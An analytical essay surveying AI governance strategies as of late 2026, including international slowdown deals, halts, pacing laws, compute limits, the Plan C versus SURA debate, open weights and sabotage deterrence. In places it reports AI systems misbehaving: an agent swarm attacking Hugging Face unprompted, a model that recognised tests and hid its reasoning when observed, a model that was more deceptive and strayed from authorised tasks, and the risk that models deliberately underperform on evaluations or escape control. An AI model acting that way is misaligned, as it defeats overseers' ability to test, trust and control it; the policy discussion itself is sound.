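Somebody would still have to decide which methods were too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all computing, but gives no procedure for deciding what to do about what they see. The procedure would affect how many dangerous experiments go ahead. Suppose two countries each have a regulator with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment. If approval from either is enough, 19 per cent of dangerous experiments go ahead. If both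 must approve, only 1 per cent do, but each country can hold up the other's harmless research.

### Does the plan depend on an economic boom?

Even with the slowdown, the economy in Plan A is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Governments later limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and selling permits to use it. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend paid from the permit sales.

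Krier considers this wildly optimistic. He argues that the plan moves too quickly from AI systems that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal and able to replace nearly all labour. He also thinks that forcing companies to publish their methods would remove much of their reason to invest. The project replies that it has defended its growth forecasts at length and expects its policies to cut AI companies' profits substantially.

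Krier says the plan promises each American $1 million a year in 2035, about 11 times current output per person. An economy would take four years to grow that much at 85 per cent a year, but 25 years at 10 per cent. If Krier is right that growth will be slower, the dividend would be far smaller, but more people would still have jobs and need it less. The safety argument for the deal doesn't depend on a boom, though the promise of one might help persuade voters and governments to accept the deal.

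### Can rapid progress stop just short of superintelligence?

Plan A requires AI systems to become good enough to do most alignment research while remaining too weak to escape control. If a billion AI researchers worked at 100 times human speed, they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. Diverting one part in 10,000 of that to forbidden research would provide 10 million researcher-years a year, far more than the human employees of all AI companies have ever done.

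The best reply is that ideas need testing, and tests need computing power that inspectors can monitor, though some ideas might need very little of it. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one commenter asked whether a secret project could develop a brain-like design and scale it up to superintelligence. Another answered that there have been few breakthroughs that work with much less computing power than leading models use. That record comes from human researchers, and a billion AI researchers might find such breakthroughs more often.

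Commercial pressure could also end the pause. Companies would be earning enormous sums from expert-level systems, and a slightly better system would be worth even more. The transparency rules would let other companies and countries see who was cheating, which is an advantage over a private promise to stop. But the rules would also leave everyone equally close to superintelligence if the pause failed.

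### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to stop earlier. Their 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommends first building an "off switch", meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI work around the world. Governments would then use it to halt frontier AI development, possibly for a long time. Barnett and Scher think this is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Buterin's soft pause would use a similar switch, but only for a year or two.

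A halt avoids the problem of stopping just short of superintelligence. It is also easier to check, because it is simpler to tell from satellite images whether a huge data centre is drawing power than for inspectors to judge what it is computing. But the world would lose many of AI's benefits, and human researchers would have to solve alignment with only today's models to help them. That could take much longer than a decade.

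Alexander argues that a long agreement is likely to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30.

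Some supporters of a halt therefore want to destroy many of the existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them. If the agreement collapsed, countries would first have to rebuild the industry, which might take many years, so the delay would outlast the treaty. But it would be much harder to persuade governments to destroy chips they have just paid for.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's proposal is less demanding than either plan. He cites the faster pace of AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

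His first step is for each leading company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they can check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could check compliance.

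Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Dave Karpf doubts that companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that every company accepts could preserve the leader's advantage. This is a good reason for governments to write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

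In November Amodei moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. One option would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

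A wait of that length would allow four to six generations of models a year. It would give people time to examine each one, but it wouldn't limit how much more capable each could be than the last. Kokotajlo thinks it obvious that aligning superintelligence will take more than three months, so Amodei's law would work only if officials were willing to extend the wait when a model failed its tests.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These restrictions are the biggest difference from Plan A, which would let China catch up in return for inspections. Amodei is asking China to slow down while it remains behind. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI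 and protect an American monopoly.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who are associated with the Institute for Progress, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. But they would prepare for it now by developing verification tools and giving the government more information about automated AI research. If that research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. Most of these preparations would be useful even if the threshold were never reached.

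### How a limit on computing power wears out

Like Buterin's soft pause, any agreement that limits computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a dangerous system needs N times the permitted computation today, it comes within the limit after

ln N / ln 6 years

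For a system that needs 100 times the limit, this is about 2.6 years. The table also shows slower rates, which a deal might achieve by restricting research.

| Computation needed, compared with the limit | Efficiency doubles each year | Triples each year | Rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
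| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, making a limit on the size of training runs ten times stricter makes it last only 1.3 years longer. Slowing that improvement to twofold a year makes every limit last more than twice as long, so a deal that restricts research can achieve more than one that only caps training runs.

Regulators could instead tighten the limit every year. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall about 60-million-fold in a decade. A laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would then exceed it in about two days. Efficiency may not improve that fast for a whole decade, but such gains are why Alexander thinks the countries have to finish their work within a few decades, before dangerous training fits on hardware that anyone could hide.

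The same arithmetic applies to the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss. At the sixfold rate, a country's hidden chips could do after 2.3 years what its entire stock can do now. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two calculations measure different things, but the second is hard to believe unless the deal also slows algorithmic progress. Plan A's openness adds to the problem, because a secret project could use everything other companies publish.

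In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further evidence against relying on computation alone. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any before them. A rule that applied only above that threshold would not have covered these models, so regulators who want to control the pace of development have to measure capabilities as well.

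Capability tests also have weaknesses. Developers can't run them until at least part of the training is complete, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting how much of it companies use for research would slow the discovery of better algorithms. One proposal on Kokotajlo's list would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20 per cent for research.

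### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had agreed to limit the pace of AI. Donald Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns in September and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Later that month he and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

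On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee at each company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. None of the four measures limits how fast the companies can develop AI.

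American competition law may also stop companies from agreeing on limits. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. The lawsuit concerns only private coordination, so a law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem.

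Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stronger law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. A national ban would slow American companies without binding Chinese ones. Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because China's progress depends heavily on American progress.

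A formal treaty would be hard to pass in Washington because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security company Gladstone AI dismissed a treaty for this reason. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people, and warn that the tools to check such a deal don't yet exist. Kokotajlo also imagines something looser than a treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. A deal between presidents would be quicker to make, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran.

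Voters may be more willing to slow down than their governments. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. At the sixfold rate, a limit on computing power set that day would be six times easier to get around a year later.

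## Strategies if no agreement comes

The AI Futures Project thinks there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Anyone who accepts that estimate also needs a strategy for the more likely case, in which no agreement comes. In the autumn of 2026, people who fear superintelligence argued publicly over whether to help the more careful companies build it first or refuse to build it at all.

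Several researchers had just refused to keep working at the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, called Coxon's departure the tipping point that led others to speak up.

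### Alexander's case for Plan C

Scott Alexander wants an AI pause that binds everybody. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue he published on Astral Codex Ten in March, a supporter proposes a mutual pause to an opponent who keeps mistaking it for a call for America to stop alone. The supporter agrees that stopping alone wouldn't work.

In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander criticises the view that people should stop alone. He calls it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and describes it as holding that companies worried about alignment should stop whatever their rivals do, and that countries should restrict AI even if others race on. On this view, employees who share the worry should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens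 if race dynamics continue anyway".

Alexander calls efforts to win a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. Plan A is his first choice, but he expects it to fail, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarised Plan C in four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
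3. They put all their effort into aligning one AI system with human values.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

The companies wouldn't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Alexander hopes that a series of ordinary fixes will keep AI systems trustworthy long enough for them to take over the research. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, he gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90 per cent chance of success. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect success with a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, and that a well-run Plan C should cut this by a little more than half. He therefore reached his 90 per cent by adjusting another guess, not by estimating how much alignment research people could finish in those months.

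His objection to SURA doesn't depend on that figure. If the most worried people leave the leading companies, the people who stay will be less worried on average. If the most careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. SURA might make a global pause more likely, but it would leave the world worse off if the pause never came.

How much damage to Plan C is worth accepting depends on how well it would have worked. Suppose campaigning raises the chance of a global pause from 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance of survival with a pause is 85 per cent, roughly Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A. The table shows how far the chance of survival under Plan C could fall before the campaign did more harm than good.

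| Chance of survival under Plan C before the campaign | Largest fall worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 4.4 percentage points |

Someone who shares Alexander's view of the odds should therefore be wary of anything that weakens the careful companies, while someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless can accept about seven times as much damage to it. Much of the disagreement about tactics comes from different views of how hard alignment is.

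### Mowshowitz on duty and resignations

In his reply of 2 November, Mowshowitz started from the duty not to build something that might kill everyone. He doesn't think moral rules always outweigh consequences, so he allows that somebody might have a good enough reason to break this one, but he puts the burden of proof on the builder. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway, and was appalled that Alexander had compared working on such a system with using a chatbot.

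Plan C relies on a version of the excuse that someone else would build the system anyway. If another company would build the same system at the same time with the same care, one researcher's refusal saves nobody. Alexander makes a stronger claim, that careful builders would make the result safer. That can justify joining a race only if the careful company is much more likely to succeed, and if joining doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain. In the earlier example of hasty and careful builders, the careful ones did better because they worked at half the speed, whereas under Plan C they would work at full speed until the last few months.

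Mowshowitz also thinks that public resignations obviously work, and asks only how much they achieve and what their downsides are. In *The Curve Bends You*, his account of an autumn conference, he credits Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, among other events, with alarming AI companies' staff and getting Washington's attention. This is only moderate evidence that resignations work, because the effect of the resignation is hard to separate from that of the attack. Later resignations may also achieve less. Robinson began his announcement by admitting that such announcements had become "something of a cliché".

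The harm a resignation does depends on who leaves. The race may slow a little if a researcher who makes models more capable resigns, but Plan C loses someone needed to carry it out if an alignment researcher does. Alexander's definition of SURA does not distinguish between the two, but a person could easily favour only the first kind of resignation.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and that many of the futures in which people survive involve Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the world should prepare for both plans, but he doesn't think each person has to, since some can leave and campaign while others stay. He denies that people worried about AI had reached a consensus for SURA, and says that few of them hold the full version.

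Mowshowitz is less optimistic than Alexander about what would happen inside the companies. Alexander thinks AI models inherit some human virtue by learning to imitate people, a claim Mowshowitz considers one of the worst in the essay. He thinks Plan C could fail in several ways even if its general approach is sound. The companies may do the work badly, and if they do align a superintelligence, they have no good plan for what to do with it. In *The Curve Bends You*, he reported that the companies feared AI was moving too fast for them to fix even the ordinary faults of current models, which is the first thing Plan C requires.

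### Stopping first, with conditions

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company pause alone. It would announce that it had stopped all its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It would move the affected employees to alignment and product work and invite other companies to do the same. If none did, it would resume the work it had stopped.

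Suppose the company is six months ahead of its closest careless rival and pauses for two months to give the others time to respond. If they ignore the pause, the company resumes with a four-month lead, having done two months of alignment research. Under Plan C, it would have spent those two months on alignment anyway, but later, when researchers would have had a more powerful system to study. The early pause uses up part of the lead at a less useful time, in exchange for a chance that everyone stops.

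Companies could instead promise to pause only once their competitors do. Alexander thought such promises would be easier to get than a pause by one company alone. Irving doubts this, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

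For countries, the fear is that China will take the lead if the United States slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. Following helps because they can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already paid to test, and buy similar training data more cheaply. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though the United States would probably keep some of it, according to ChinaTalk.

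This weakens the objection to a national slowdown but barely weakens the objection to a single company slowing down. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could still follow OpenAI and Google. The cycling comparison also fails if the leader stops for good, because a rider who uses a slipstream to keep up can still overtake.

Plan C also needs a lead, and somebody has to decide when the lead is large enough to use. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects that no lead will ever feel large enough, because people keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. If the same is true of companies, they will complete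 the first step of Plan C but never reach the second.

### Buterin's objection to racing

Buterin joined the debate on 28 November with "medium confidence" in his position. He argued against Plan C by citing Alexander's earlier essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. In it, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are right, such as reasoned debate. He urged people to use the second kind, because otherwise the right side wins only by luck.

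Racing to build superintelligence is a weapon of the first kind, because more chips and faster research help a careless company as much as a careful one. Buterin applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Plan C fails that test if every company thinks it is the careful one. Buterin compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his side to dominate AI. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are basically the same in practice.

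Buterin attributes the change to AI circles around San Francisco taking a narrower view of who is on their side. He thinks they once hoped to build a coalition of nearly everybody and now hope that a few trusted people will win.

Buterin also has practical objections, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Plan C assumes that people can align a powerful system and separate its capabilities from its safety, and that the leader can stay in control during a hurried race. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might see the others' faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, which would give it reasons to become more secretive and trust fewer people.

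Plan C has a serious timing problem because the time available depends on the nearest rival that won't stop, however careful that rival is. Suppose the leading company is seven months ahead of the careless companies but only one month ahead of another careful one. If both careful companies stop, they have seven months for alignment, but if the second keeps going, the first has one month before it loses the lead. If four careful companies each had an independent 80 per cent chance of honouring the pause, the chance that all four did would be 41 per cent.

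Buterin also worries about who would benefit if the plan worked. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that national schemes for sharing AI wealth would mainly help citizens of the company's own country and give others no legal claim. A dividend for Americans, for example, would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people. Such exclusion would give other countries a reason to build their own systems or disrupt the leader's, even though it isn't an existential catastrophe by itself.

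### Wars, militias and doomsday machines

Alexander replied that he had always preferred bargaining. His first choice is a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that those companies may fail to arrange one, but he doesn't see why the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't tell Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

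Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, answered with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico prepare to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and a country builds enough of them to threaten everybody in order to stop a worse country from doing the same.

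These comparisons differ over where the danger comes from. Ukraine's army endangers the invader and makes Ukraine safer, but a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to its builders as to anyone else. Alexander's comparison fits well if careful builders would almost certainly succeed, because the main danger would then be that the worse side would win. If even careful builders would probably fail, Pace's examples fit better, because a victory by the better side would also be a disaster.

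In Pace's examples, a government could stop both groups, whereas Alexander asks what people should do if nobody stops either. The comparison with the militia is a good argument for governments to treat careful and careless companies alike, but it doesn't help an employee judge whether resigning would make the world safer.

### Plan C against the events of autumn 2026

Plan C requires companies to hold back despite strong competitive pressure not to. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, also describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its model Astra was very good at hacking. Astra could tell about half the time that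 it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, instead of releasing it in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

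This is evidence that a company will give up a product for safety, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence for Plan C, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and so lost only weeks and kept its position. The two cases also suggest, but can't establish, that OpenAI holds a model back when tests reveal a problem but releases it when the tests can't settle whether there is one. Tests would usually be inconclusive for a system clever enough to recognise them, and Plan C would need companies to stop in that situation.

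On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

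The report supports part of Alexander's argument. The leading companies are further ahead than they appear from their public models, and many of their employees see the danger but have not resigned. But if the companies keep models secret, each has to guess what its rivals have, and it may overestimate them and refuse to pause.

Keeping a model private also falls short of the pause that Plan C requires, because the company can still use the model to build the next one, and the model can escape control without being released. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed in these statements to stop at a particular point.

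The case for staying inside a company also assumes that managers listen to worried employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Whoever is right, the researchers feared that how the company had talked about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly. Employees who stay to influence a company but are afraid to speak give it their work without influencing it.

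### Sharing defences, opening models and splitting them

Buterin's alternative begins with d/acc. He wants defensive AI tools to be so widely available that no single organisation has a decisive advantage. He also sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that publish open-weight models, and dislikes the label "distillation attackers" for those that learn from closed models. If everyone can run a strong model, countries and institutions depend less on a few firms.

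ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be twice as far behind without American models to follow. If so, open-weight models are partly a product of the race between closed companies, not an independent alternative to it. If the closed companies hid their best models for long periods, as some of their employees want, their lead over everyone else could grow. Open models would still help hospitals and small countries defend themselves against ordinary attackers, but they would be a weaker check on the leading companies.

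EconoTimes reports a separate proposal for a "transparent sandbox", in which different countries would each hold part of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No country or company could run the model alone, so any one of them could stop it. This is almost the opposite of publishing the weights, which gives everyone the whole model. It suits people who think open release is too dangerous. Buterin ends his essay with what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights.

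Splitting a model across countries would slow it down, because language models produce text a small piece at a time and the calculation for each piece would have to pass through every country involved. If a full circuit took a fifth of a second, 1,000 pieces would take more than three minutes. That delay may be tolerable for research that several governments want to watch closely. A harder problem is that the company that made the model could keep a complete copy unless the countries split it from the beginning of training. The arrangement also controls only who can run the model, so a misaligned model could still do harm through its answers if the countries didn't notice in time to stop it.

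### Naam's case for many competing AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, welcomes competition more than Buterin does. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. Naam compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church therefore had to control the presses. Naam thinks printing did threaten the Church's power, but that the Pope was wrong to treat this as a danger to the world.

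He doesn't expect one company to win automatically, because people can switch between AI models far more easily than between operating systems. He considers several closed companies much safer than one, and open-weight models safer still. He also wants developers to use each other's AI systems to check their own. On cybersecurity, he expects attacks to get worse in the near term but defenders to win in the long run, and he notes that many current attackers get past the safeguards of closed models instead of using open ones.

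These are good reasons to doubt that AI will become a monopoly through ordinary business. They are less convincing if AI systems start to improve themselves, because a company whose AI is better at AI research might then pull ahead even if its customers were free to leave. Rival systems can check each other only if they don't share faults, and in the debate over *AI 2027* Demski expected companies with similar methods and data to produce similar systems.

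When an interviewer asked what would change his mind, Naam said he would have to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This concession is unusually clear, because Alexander, Mowshowitz and Pace believe exactly that, but it leaves open what evidence would persuade him. Models that escape control in tests, or attack companies without being asked to, show that AI systems can act against people's wishes, but not that one could kill everybody. By the time anyone could show that directly, open-weight models almost as powerful might already be available, and nobody could recall them. A plural approach would be safer if its supporters decided in advance how capable a model must be before they stop publishing weights.

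His condition also doesn't cover people's misuse of AI. A model that could never threaten humanity by itself might still help a small group make a pathogen, and many competing models would make it easier for the group to find one that would help.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin by secretly interfering with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them.

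Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM roughly describes the situation the great powers are already in, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Plan A would use a similar threat to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM is meant to work without one.

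The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to discover a project and stop it before it succeeds. Suppose spies notice a dangerous project in time nine times out of ten, and sabotage stops it in eight of every ten attempts. Then 28 per cent of projects get through. If states attempted five such projects, the chance of stopping all of them would be only 19 per cent. Leong's objection therefore applies in full, unless the threat deters states from trying. Detection would also get harder as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needed.

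The larger risk is war, because a state with nuclear weapons might not accept the bombing of its data centres as a limited act. Habryka told Alexander that people should obviously be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory was working towards superintelligence. Alexander answered that this matters in only a small fraction of possible futures, those in which the American government takes alignment very seriously and China doesn't. But a government that doesn't care about alignment could still fear losing power to a rival with superintelligence.

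### The options side by side

| Strategy | What has to be true | If alignment proves hard | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Careful companies keep a lead, stop in time and can align a system before others catch up | The lead runs out before the work is finished | The companies release a misaligned system, or never stop racing |
| SURA | Resignations and pauses slow the race or win support for laws | It becomes more attractive, because Plan C had less to lose | Less careful companies take the lead and no law follows |
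| A pause by one company, with conditions | Rivals can see the pause and some of them join | It gives enough time only if most rivals join | The company resumes with a smaller lead |
| Shared defensive AI and open-weight models | Defences keep pace with attacks, and nobody gets far ahead | Defences may hold against weaker misaligned systems, but not a dominant one | A small group uses an open model for an attack that defences can't stop |
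| Weights split between countries | No one keeps a full copy, and the countries stay independent | Any country can stop the system, if it notices the danger | Someone steals or rebuilds the whole model |
| Plural AI | No single model can threaten human survival | Many systems may share the same fault | Misaligned systems cooperate, or one pulls ahead |
| Deterrence by sabotage | States can find and damage a rival's project in time | It delays superintelligence and leaves more time for research | States miss a project, or an attack starts a war |

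Some of these strategies conflict. Open-weight models shrink the lead that Plan C depends on. A company that succeeds at Plan C also becomes the obvious target for sabotage, because a foreign government can see that it is about to build superintelligence but can't verify its good intentions. The company could reassure that government by letting foreign inspectors in and promising other countries a share of the gains, but it would then be negotiating the kind of agreement that Plan C assumes won't exist.
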